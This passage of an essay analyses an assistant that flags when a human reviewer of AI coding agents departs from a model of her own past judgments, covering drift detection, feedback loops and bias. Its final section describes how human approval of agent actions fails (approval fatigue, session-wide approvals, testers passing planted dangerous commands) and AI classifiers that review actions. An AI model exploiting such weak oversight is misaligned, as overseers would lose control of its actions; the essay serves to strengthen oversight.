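An invented example shows how a fair algorithm can have this effect. Two groups of 100 defendants pose the same risk. Without the algorithm, judges release 60 from the first group and 50 from the second. The algorithm recommends releasing 80 from each group, including everyone the judges already release, so following it would close the gap. But the judges accept only 15 of the 20 additional recommendations for the first group and 10 of the 30 for the second. Releases rise in both groups, to 75 and 60, but the gap between them grows from 10 to 15.

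Chen's remedy, reminding judges of their own rulings in similar cases, appeals to their self-image. If a judge sees herself as someone who treats like cases alike, a reminder gives her a reason of her own to look again, whereas to follow a recommendation she would have to accept that a machine knows better.

Later work by the same researcher points to a different motive. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a released defendant is arrested for a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm advised release.

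If judges mainly want protection from blame, reminders of their own rulings may persuade them less than recommendations do. A judge who follows a reminder and turns out to be wrong can cite only her own past rulings. Ignoring a reminder may also leave a record of her inconsistency, which gives her a reason to dislike the tool.

Concern about image can also make people reject help. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people disregarded AI recommendations because of how following them would look, even when other people's opinions had no effect on their pay. In another experiment, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. A reviewer whose manager sees every change of mind might therefore keep a bad decision to avoid looking careless. Showing flags only to her and giving her manager totals for the whole team would be safer.

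A court could test Chen's argument by randomly assigning some judges to receive recommendations and others to receive reminders of their own past rulings, then recording how often the judges changed their decisions for each group of defendants. If Chen is right, judges should act on reminders more often than on recommendations, and more evenly across the groups.

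## Can it tell drift from noise and from learning?

Suppose the coding reviewer relaxes about scripts on test servers and scores them 0.02 points lower each working day. After 250 working days, about a year, she gives a 2 to a script she would once have given a 7. Nobody notices because her scoring barely changes from one day to the next.

Flags may not reveal the change either. Say the assistant flags any score at least three points from the prediction, and the company keeps refitting the policy model to her decisions from the last fifty working days. The average decision in that data is about 25 days old, so the model predicts scores only about half a point above her current ones. The gap stays at about half a point however far her scores fall, because each refit includes her newer, lower scores.

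A frozen model from before the change keeps predicting 7, but as she gets more lenient, her typical score takes 150 working days, or seven months, to fall three points below that. To catch a slow change sooner, the company has to add up many differences that are each too small to flag.

The assistant also has to tell drift from learning, since both last, unlike noise. An overseer may score test servers lower because she has found out that the security team cut them off from the customer database. A frozen model is then a poor basis for flags, because it would still compare her scores with a standard she had good reason to drop. Running both models makes sense, with the updating one used for flags and the frozen one used to watch for trends.

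### A running count of disagreements

One way to watch for a trend is to count how often her first answers disagree with the frozen model. The count should leave out requests where the model has low confidence, because disagreement there is weak evidence of a trend. Suppose this leaves 100 requests a day, and she normally disagrees with the model on 10% of them. The company wants to know soon if the rate rises to 20%.

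A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control, updates after every case:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is 1 if she disagrees with the model and 0 if she agrees. The constant k lies between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting, so 0.15 is a natural choice. S starts at 0, rises by 0.85 with each disagreement and falls by 0.15 with each agreement, but never goes below 0. One disagreement followed by three agreements leaves S at 0.40, and another disagreement raises it to 1.25.

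At the normal rate of 10%, S tends to fall by 0.05 per case and keeps returning to 0. At 20%, it tends to rise by 0.05 per case. If the alarm goes off at 5, detection therefore takes up to about 100 cases on average, or one day's work. (The true average is nearer 80, because the floor at 0 cancels some of the falls.)

An alarm threshold of 5 is too sensitive for someone this busy, though, because chance alone would trigger a false alarm about once in 2,400 cases, or every five weeks. Raising the threshold to 10 cuts false alarms to about one in 200,000 cases, and the company still detects the doubling within about two days.

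These figures assume that each disagreement is independent of the last. In a batch of nearly identical requests, a single change of mind could produce ten disagreements in a row and set off the alarm, so the company should count each batch once. The choice of k also limits how small a rise the method can detect. If her disagreement rate rises only to 13%, S still tends to fall, and the alarm will go off only by chance.

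Running an ordinary significance test after every case can produce many false alarms, because each test has a small chance of being wrong and the chances add up. When Li (2026) tried this in *Who Drifted* on AI judges, which are language models that score the output of other AI systems, the repeated test gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li also tried a close relative of the cumulative sum, tuned to keep false alarms to about 10%. It met that target but detected a subtle change in the judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on another. Li's own method detected the same change in 97% and 83% of runs. It works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by ten is at most 10%, however long the betting goes on, so a tenfold gain can serve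 as the alarm.

### Repeat cases

Repeat cases test the reviewer's old standard directly, whereas a frozen model only approximates it. The direction of her changes also helps separate drift from noise. The coding reviewer changed her ruling on 6 of 50 repeat cases. If she is merely noisy, changes from "escalate" to "allow" should be about as common as changes the other way. If all six go in one direction, she has probably drifted, since chance would produce that result only about 3% of the time. This works only if the company picks the repeat cases at random. If it repeats only requests that she escalated, every change will be towards "allow".

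In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) measured how much experts' scores move when nothing about the case has changed. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. An AI system had generated six of the ideas in each round. The seventh, a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the participant's field, was the same in both rounds, and participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated. Participants rated every idea on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

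The unchanged idea's overall score rose by 0.44 points on average. The margin of error ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise was not statistically significant. Reliability was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means that everyone gave the same score twice. The random error in one rating had a standard deviation of 1.585 points. Comparing two ratings involves two such errors, so the smallest change in one person's score that counts as real is

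1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Someone who gave an idea a 7 in the first round and a 3 in the second might not have changed their standard at all.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each criterion counted towards the overall score and found no significant change in these weights. The estimates are for the group as a whole, so individuals' weights could still have moved in opposite directions.

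Despite the title, these results are better evidence of noise than of drift. Individual scores changed a lot, but the group's average didn't clearly change, and the rise in scores wasn't significantly larger for people who had waited longer between rounds. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the participant's seniority didn't explain the scores either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the criteria, or compared the old idea with the different AI ideas they had seen since.

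Between rounds, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea that each person rated in both rounds rose by 0.44. When they subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the difference was −0.16. With only one repeated idea per person, this estimate is noisy. Its margin of error ran from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible.

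Averaging n repeat cases divides the limit by √n if their errors are independent. With 16 cases, the limit falls to 4.4 / 4 = 1.1 points, and the coding reviewer's drift on test servers can be detected after about 55 working days instead of 150. All 16 should be requests of the same kind, because otherwise growing leniency about test servers could cancel out growing strictness about something else.

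If she rates all 16 cases on one bad afternoon, her errors won't be independent. If they correlate at 0.2, the limit for 16 cases is 2.2 points, and adding more cases would never bring it below about 2. Repeating one case a day would spread the 16 over three weeks and take up only half a percent of her work.

### When dangerous requests become rare

Some drift happens because the thing being judged becomes less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. When the share stayed at 50%, participants' judgments didn't change.

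The effect appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, or told them to give the same answer if a dot came up again. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals, which are closer to the overseer's work. Participants played members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

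If the coding agents improve and dangerous scripts become rare, the reviewer may therefore start to escalate scripts that she used to allow. The company might then conclude from her escalations that the agents are as risky as ever. She can't rely on her efforts to stay consistent, because the people who saw the dots failed even when they were paid to try. Comparing her decisions with those of a frozen model would reveal the change.

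But feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and, in one half of it, told them whether each answer was right. Without feedback, people again called more dots blue as blue dots became rare, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. This is probably because, when targets are rare, most of the mistakes people hear about are false alarms, so they become more reluctant to say "blue".

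Trained people may also be less prone to widening a category. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to spot abnormal white blood cells, often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. The share fell less than in the dot experiments, which may matter because *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, found larger shifts where the difference in prevalence was larger.

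The security team tells the coding reviewer when she has escalated something harmless, but she rarely hears about a dangerous script she allowed. As dangerous scripts become rarer, she'll hear about more false alarms for each real catch, which could make her too lenient. Since the company can't predict which way her judgments will drift, it should keep two cumulative sums, one for unexpected escalations and one for unexpected approvals.

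### Criteria that change during the work

People also work out what they want by looking at examples. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In sessions of 40 minutes or less, they watched nine practitioners grade the output of a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets, and build automatic checks to match their grades. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

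One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. Flags could easily encourage this. A reviewer who has just understood a new kind of request might suppress a better judgment because it doesn't match her old ones.

Not every new criterion reflects a better understanding of the task. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing a model's outputs. The researchers ask how much of this was real criteria drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. The coding company could wait a month and see whether the reviewer still applies a new criterion to requests from different agents. If she does, it has probably become part of her standard.

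An overseer's standard can settle without becoming more accurate. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbots grew more familiar with the criteria over the first two rounds, but their evaluations didn't necessarily become more accurate.

Criteria drift affects when to freeze a model. A model fitted to the reviewer's first weeks would preserve a standard that she was still forming, and her later decisions would look like drift. The company should wait until she answers repeat cases consistently. It could also freeze a new model every three months and keep the old ones, which would help show when any change happened.

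It is harder to find out what changed than when. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from examples. It is based on the principle that scoring requires knowing what items with the same score have in common and how they differ from items with other scores. The company could make that comparison for each of two months. If passwords separated the reviewer's 7s from her 2s in March but not in June, she would have a specific change to confirm or correct.

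### Who or what has changed?

The reviewer can disagree with the frozen model more often even if she hasn't changed how she judges requests. Suppose she disagrees with it on 5% of requests for test servers and 25% of requests for live servers, which are harder to judge. If a quarter of the requests concern live servers, the overall rate is 10%. If a new project raises their share to three quarters, the overall rate becomes 20%, although she treats each kind of request as before.

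The company can avoid this false alarm by giving each kind of request its own k. Hospitals make a similar adjustment when they monitor surgeons with cumulative sum charts, so that a surgeon who takes riskier patients doesn't look worse. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose using such charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. New kinds of request are harder to handle, because the company has no normal rate for them and the frozen model may predict them badly.

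A frozen model can also change if it relies on an outside provider's language model to read the scripts, because an update by the provider could alter what it reports about passwords. The company should therefore run the frozen model on a fixed set of old requests from time to time and check that it gives the same answers.

Li uses the same idea to tell a changed AI judge from a change in the product it scores. People label a fixed set of items once, and the judge keeps scoring items from that set during its ordinary work. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores on them change, the judge has changed. Li tested this with a real change of model, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 fixed items and one check for every five new cases, the method caught the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and a quarter as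 many checks, it caught the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Too few checks can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the sparse checks were so slow to detect it that the method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Repeat cases serve the same purpose for a human reviewer as the fixed items do for the judge. If she gets only a few a month, the company will probably notice the rise in disagreement long before it can tell whether she caused it.

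Putting these checks together gives a rough guide:

| What has changed | Her answers to repeat cases | Her disagreement with the frozen model on new requests | The frozen model's answers on old requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her standard | Shift in one direction | Rises | Stay the same |
| Her noise | Change more often, in both directions | Usually rises | Stay the same |
| The mix of requests | No shift | Rises overall, but not within each kind | Stay the same |
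| The language model that reads the scripts | No shift | Usually rises | Change |

Fixed cases gradually stop resembling current work, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend combining them with human review of new cases.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review at Netflix, where AI judges check short texts that explain why the service recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts. An alert goes out if a judge's rate of agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. No judge fell that far during a five-week test, so nobody knows yet how well the response to an alert would work.

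The Netflix system can also miss a change in the standard itself. When its experts revise the guidelines, the raters and the judges both adopt the new version, so they can continue to agree with each other.

### Has the reviewer improved?

Suppose the checks show a real change in the reviewer's judgment: her average score for a certain kind of script has fallen from 6 to 4. She is now more accurate if those scripts deserve less than a 5, and less accurate if they deserve more. Her records contain her scores but not the true risk, so no statistic calculated from them can show whether she has improved.

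The pattern of a change may help distinguish learning from drift. If an overseer suddenly becomes less strict on the day of a security update, and only for the servers it covered, that suggests she learned something. A gradual drop in strictness across all kinds of request looks more like habit or fatigue. But the sudden change could come from misreading the update announcement, and the gradual one from correctly realising that she used to be too strict.

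Examination boards in England avoid the problem by deciding the right mark in advance. Their check has to work on a large scale, as Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator, counted more than 17 million scripts and around 73,000 examiner contracts in that summer's exams for 16- to 18-year-olds. *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, a government guide, explains the usual method for marking on screen. Senior examiners agree on a mark for some students' answers, and the board mixes these "seeds" at random into each examiner's work without identifying them. Anyone who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop, retrain and pass a check before continuing.

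One board, WJEC, uses seeds throughout the marking period. Its senior staff also review each examiner's work and decide whether to keep the marks, adjust them or have a senior examiner mark the scripts again. The coding company could similarly recheck decisions that a reviewer made before anyone noticed a problem, provided those decisions can still be reversed.

Unlike repeat cases, seeds can expose an examiner who has always been too generous. The coding company could combine the two by having the security team agree on scores for 50 old requests and asking the reviewer to judge them again. If her new answers are closer to the agreed scores than her old ones were, she has probably learned something. If they are further away, her standard has probably slipped.

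This makes the security team the authority, but its standard may also drift, or may have been wrong from the start. Li points out that the fixed items have the same limit. If people's idea of a good answer changes, the old labels no longer reliably show whether the judge has changed, and someone has to relabel the items.

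## What if the past judgments were wrong?

Suppose the coding reviewer has always given higher risk scores to scripts from agents run by the company's overseas office than to identical scripts from headquarters, and has never noticed. The policy model learns this habit along with her good ones. If she then scores an overseas request fairly, the score is unusually low for her, and the assistant flags it.

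The main objection to this design is that an assistant that compares people with their own past judgments holds them to their errors and prejudices as firmly as to their skill. The security team may eventually discover that the overseer's standard is wrong, but by then the flags may have helped keep it in place for months.

### The price of blocked learning

For any one kind of request, her error has two parts:

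mean squared error = bias² + noise²

There is no third term because noise pushes her scores up as often as down, so any interaction with the bias averages out. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, she scores overseas requests 8 points too high on average, with noise of 6:

| | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags, no learning | 8 | 6 | 100 |
| Flags halve her noise | 8 | 3 | 73 |
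| She learns without flags | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| She learns, and flags halve her noise | 2 | 3 | 13 |

Even if flags removed all her noise, her error would still be 64, which is worse than she could achieve through learning alone. If flags stop her from learning, the assistant does harm, because her error ends up at 73 instead of 40.

How much this matters depends on how likely she was to learn. If she had less than a 45% chance of correcting her bias unaided, flags would lower her expected error even if they blocked all learning. Flags might instead slow her learning without stopping it. In that case, with her noise halved, her error would still be below 40 as long as her bias fell below about 5.6. Nobody appears to have measured how much flags slow learning, but the risk is plausible. In the study of criteria drift, one participant gave an output a bad grade just to match earlier grades.

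### Habits that survive averaging

A policy model averages out random slips, but not influences that always push the same way. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses. It predicts what a radiologist will say, but the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgment. The two can differ when the radiologist is tired, neglects how rare a disease is, or expects a positive scan after a run of negative ones. Studies suggest errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift, yet Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no software for automating medical judgments that accounted for fatigue. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about algorithms that infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

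Quick decisions may contain more of this bias. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook, which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern, apparently because people choose friends more deliberately than they react to posts. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The coding reviewer has less than two and a half minutes per request, so her log may have the same problem as the feed.

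The company can correct for an influence on the overseer's judgments once someone has identified it. Suppose tiredness makes the overseer score requests one point lower, on a 0-to-10 scale, in the last two hours of an eight-hour day. If the model leaves out the hour, the assistant can catch some of this leniency, but every prediction will be a quarter of a point too low because the late scores pull down the average. The company could instead include the hour when fitting the model, then make every prediction as if the request had arrived at ten in the morning.

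The same method could correct for prejudice by predicting a score for each overseas request as if it came from headquarters. But that would also remove any justified caution, for instance if the overseas office's scripts contain more mistakes of a kind the log doesn't record.

### Training on its own influence

Flags can also change the data that the next policy model learns from. *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (2023) describes this loop in hiring, where a model learns from biased past decisions, its outputs influence new decisions, and those decisions become training data for the next model.

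Suppose the reviewer escalates 90% of the overseas office's requests for database access and allows 10%, though all of them are harmless. The assistant flags every "allow", and she reverses half of them, so the log ends up with 95% escalations. A model fitted to these final answers assigns half the probability to the next "allow". If she also comes to think of escalating as her normal practice, her first answers may shift to 95% escalations too. Reversing half of the flagged answers again would then leave only 2.5% of requests allowed. After three rounds, she allows only one request in 80. The model's accuracy on her first answers rises from 90% to 97.5% over the same rounds, which the company could mistake for progress.

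Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far bias can grow when a model's outputs become training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If training adds at most δ to the bias already in the data, the total growth is never more than

(m + k) / m × δ

Adding fresh human labels lowers the limit. The size of δ depends on how the model makes its predictions. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of health workers, two thirds labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the more likely label labels everyone a nurse, while one that assigns "nurse" at random two thirds of the time preserves the original proportions. Flags work more like the first model, because they appear only on the rarer answer.

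The multiplier can be small overall but large for one kind of request, if flags are concentrated there. If flags determine 8 of the reviewer's 200 daily decisions, the overall multiplier is 200/192, or about 1.04. But suppose she has begun to judge the overseas office fairly, and flags lead her to return to her old judgment on eight of its ten daily requests. The multiplier for that office is then 10/2, or 5. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes that the model labels a random selection of cases, while flags are raised on her departures.

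The overseer may not notice the effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that working with a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as working with an accurate one increased their accuracy. Yet participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

To break the loop, the company needs decisions that flags haven't influenced. Fitting the model to her first answers helps, but past flags may already have shaped those answers. The company should keep her log from before she had the assistant and collect new decisions during regular periods without flags. Switching flags off for a random half of the overseas requests would also keep the multiplier for that office at 2 or below, though habits she picked up from flags on the other half could still affect her decisions on this half.

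Logged reasons help sort the decisions that flags influenced. If the overseer raises a score and gives the password on line 40 as her reason, someone can check that the password is there, and the new score reflects her own reading of the script. If she raises it without giving a reason, she may have just followed the flag, and the company should keep the revised score out of the training data.

The timing model, which determines when the assistant raises a flag, needs similar care. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies risk scores that lead people to intervene. If the intervention works, the high-risk cases turn out well, and a new score fitted to those results underestimates their risk. In the same way, the reviewer might learn from flags to check for shared passwords, which would make her lapses on those scripts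 rare. A timing model refitted to the new data could then stop flagging those scripts, and she might become careless again.

### Using the model as a mirror

A supporter of the assistant could reply that the company can use the same policy model to show the reviewer her bias. It could take 500 old overseas requests, change only the office from "overseas" to "headquarters", and run the model again. If the predicted scores fall by 8 points out of 100, the office itself seems to affect her judgment. She could never see this in a single decision, because other features of the request might explain its score.

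There is some evidence that people accept this kind of demonstration more readily than a direct look at their own decisions. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments. They had more than 6,000 participants in total, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*. In the first experiment, people rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively African American or white.

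The researchers then told participants how a host's race can affect such ratings. They showed each participant one of four sets of ratings: the participant's own, the participant's own presented as an algorithm's, the participant's own presented as another person's, or those of a real algorithm based on the participant's preferences. Participants judged on a scale from 1 to 7 how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings.

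Participants saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm than in ratings they knew were their own, even when the two were identical. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's ratings as in other people's. Results were similar in further experiments on age, gender and attractiveness. The difference appeared for features people would be ashamed to use, like race, but not for defensible ones, like star ratings.

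Celiktutan and colleagues link this to the bias blind spot, people's tendency to notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. People examining their own decisions remember what they were thinking, and they may not remember thinking about race. They can judge an algorithm only by the pattern of its results.

The final experiment let participants correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so if they thought an algorithm had produced the ratings, and the corrected ratings were less biased. But correcting existing ratings doesn't show that participants would rate the next listing more fairly. They might also blame the algorithm for their own bias.

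The researchers also told participants which bias to look for. A reviewer who sees only a flag isn't told this, and the flag may appear on a decision where she avoided the bias. A monthly summary of how the model's predictions change with the office would be much closer to the experiment. Even then, she might resist the conclusion. In Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge says that summaries of people's own decisions help them recognise bias, but self-protective motives still interfere.

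Two experiments with biased algorithms give further reason for caution. *Michael is better than Mehmet* simulated hiring and found that people with more positive attitudes towards the applicants appeared more likely to notice the algorithm's bias and correct for it. *The Effects of Judge's AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot* (Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller, 2025) reports a pilot experiment on promotion decisions, which unexpectedly found that people with a strong bias blind spot were more likely to follow biased advice. The people who most need their biases flagged may therefore be the least likely to use the flags well, so the company shouldn't let the reviewer choose which biases to test for.

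A summary of past judgments can also mislead. Amazon tested a hiring algorithm in 2015 that favoured men's résumés. Morewedge blames the managers whose decisions it would have learned from, noting that women made up only 39% of the workforce that year. That figure alone can't show that the managers were at fault, because it also depends on who applied. Likewise, the overseas office's higher scores could reflect a real difference that the log leaves out. The summary gives the reviewer a question, but she still has to read some of the scripts to answer it.

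### What she did or what she would endorse

The assistant doesn't have to use the reviewer's past decisions as its reference point. It could use the decisions she would endorse on reflection, or ignore her views and use a rule or the true outcome. The choice determines which overseas requests get a flag:

| Reference point | Where the company gets it | What the assistant flags |
|---|---|---|
| What she did | Her log | A fair score, because it is unusual for her |
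| What she endorses on reflection | A slow second look at a sample of old requests | An unfair score, if she rejects the habit once she has thought about it |
| A rule or an outcome | Company policy or records of incidents | An unfair score, whatever she thinks of the habit |

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue for the second standard. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. They define the error in a decision as

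ε = D − D*

where D is the actual choice and D* the considered one. A typical recommender system assumes that ε averages zero, so that people choose correctly apart from noise. A policy model fitted to the reviewer's log makes the same assumption. If she would reject her habit on reflection, her ε for overseas requests averages 8 points, and the assumption is wrong.

The company could estimate D* by having her judge 100 old requests again, with the office hidden and ten minutes for each, which would take about 17 hours. The differences between her old and new scores would show where her log poorly reflects her considered judgment. This small sample might be enough for a rough correction, since Goldberg's models of psychologists worked fairly well with only about 86 cases.

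It is hard to know when someone has reflected enough. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of people new framings and suggestions and checking whether their decisions change. If the decisions stay the same, the people may have reached reflective equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect, and one reason is that a firm prejudice would pass it. A reviewer who sincerely believes that the overseas office is careless will give the same answer however the company frames the request.

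Considered judgments can also change later. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, points out that after months or even decades of experience, people may regret a choice they once endorsed. It isn't obvious which view should count. Ludwig and colleagues exclude this problem by definition, because they require a choice to be right only given what the person could have known at the time. Nagaraj finds that too extreme.

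For a single request, the definition seems reasonable. If the reviewer carefully approved a script that later did damage for a reason nobody could have foreseen, her approval wasn't a lapse. But if she looks back at 100 approvals and would now refuse 30 of them on the same facts, her old endorsement is a poor reference point. The company should date her considered judgments and repeat the exercise, perhaps every six months.

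Reflection should also count for less here than in the private choices that Ludwig and colleagues mostly discuss. Of the people who met an adviser in one retirement programme, 28% raised their savings immediately, 56% waited for their next pay rise and 16% didn't raise them. All of them may have been right, because their circumstances and wishes differed. But the reviewer is judging risks to other people, and her wishes don't make an overseas script more dangerous. Where the company has a sound rule or a reliable record of outcomes, that should take precedence over even her considered opinion.

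An assistant that helps her reflect could also influence what she concludes. Nagaraj warns that AI systems can flatter people's stated preferences or sound so authoritative that people stop thinking, and suggests safeguards such as dissenting explanations. In a small simulation, Nagaraj had AI agents choose between a practical car and a luxury one. A general reminder about practicality didn't overcome one agent's built-in bias, but a prompt to reflect after it had chosen the luxury car did. This is only a hint that asking afterwards can work, because Nagaraj had programmed the agent with a considered preference it could return to.

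### Three ways to answer a flag

If a flag only lets the reviewer change or keep her decision, the company can't tell whether she made a mistake, had information the model lacked, or has changed her mind about a whole class of requests. She needs a separate reply for each case, and each reply should affect the model differently.

On request 171, she revises her score from 2 to 7, citing the password on line 40. A model of what she usually does should still learn from the 2, because she gave it unaided. A model of what she endorses should learn from the 7 if her reason checks out. The flag can count as a success for the model that decides when to speak.

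The overseer may keep her rating of 2 and explain that the security team replaced the password that morning. Her decision shouldn't change how the model treats shared passwords in general, so the company should mark the request as an exception and look for reasons that recur. If overseers give a replaced password as a reason for 12 of 40 kept decisions, the company should start recording password changes as a feature.

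**The overseer can declare a change of policy.** Suppose she decides that she has been unfair to the overseas office and will now score its scripts like everyone else's. She writes down which requests this covers and the date it starts. The company then stops using her earlier decisions on those requests to generate flags. Until the company has enough new decisions to fit a model, the assistant can compare her scores with the rule she has written. If she slips back into the old habit, the assistant will now flag it.

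Without the third reply, the model could take weeks to adjust to a change in her standard. Suppose her scores for one kind of script drop overnight from 7 to 3, and the company refits the model every day to her last fifty working days. The prediction falls gradually and stays at least three points above her new scores for about twelve working days. If the assistant flags gaps of that size, nearly every such script will carry a flag that pushes her back towards the standard she has rejected. If she declares the change, flags could instead reduce the noise around her new standard, which is how her error could reach 13 in the earlier example.

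The coding reviewer might also want to put off the decision if she can't yet tell which of the three replies is right. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a hypothetical "guardian angel" that warns people before they do something they may regret and offers options such as deferring, adding a safeguard or asking someone else to check. It is meant to serve what people will endorse later rather than their impulse at the moment. The reviewer could use the same options, and the model should learn nothing from the request until she decides.

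Declaring a change is the most powerful reply and the easiest to misuse, because it can stop a whole class of flags at once. For example, a reviewer tired of warnings about test servers could declare that test servers are safe. The security team should therefore approve each change and recheck a sample of the decisions made under it. The frozen model should stay unchanged so that the company can still see how far her new policy has moved from the old one.

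## What could it add to the oversight of AI systems?

A flag can only bring an overseer back to her usual standard, so its value is limited by how good that standard is. The standard can be poor among people who approve the actions of AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it.

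Two common oversight jobs are approving actions and rating what AI models write so that a developer can train or evaluate the models. A policy model would be useful in different ways in each.

### Approving an agent's actions

The coding reviewer's log should record each request, her answers to it, and how much each approval covers. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of the coding agent Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A session-wide approval lets later requests through without anyone reading them, so the policy model should treat it as a different answer from a one-time approval.

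The assistant could flag an approval whose scope is unusual for the reviewer. Suppose she nearly always approves database commands one at a time, but late one afternoon she approves them for a whole session. The assistant flags this and lists four sessions in which she approved similar commands individually. The flag prompts her to check what else the agent could now run without asking.

### How overseers wear down

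Most requests for approval are harmless and answering them is dull, so people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests. The announcement of August 2026 gives the figure as 97%. Hospitals have the same problem with alerts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. At OpenAI, a second AI agent can review Codex's requests in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 720 needed approval and the AI reviewer approved 713, or 99%. Perhaps nearly all such requests deserve approval. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which give them something substantial to judge.

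The planted command is better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The coding reviewer passes 50 requests in two hours. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who got through the most requests may have been careless from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. None of these company reports gives review times, so we don't know whether people also decided faster as they tired.

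If we take the figures at face value, flags could help people like these only a little. An ideal assistant that restored tired testers to the standard of fresh ones would have them refuse 17 dangerous commands in 100 instead of 5, and they would still approve the other 83. Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through.

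A policy model fitted to reflexive approvals could even do harm. If its predictions reflected only a reviewer's 97% approval rate, an approval would score 0.04 bits of surprise and a refusal 5.1 bits. The assistant would then question only the refusals, which may be the few decisions the reviewer thought about. To avoid this, the company could fit the model only to decisions where the log shows that the reviewer opened the script.

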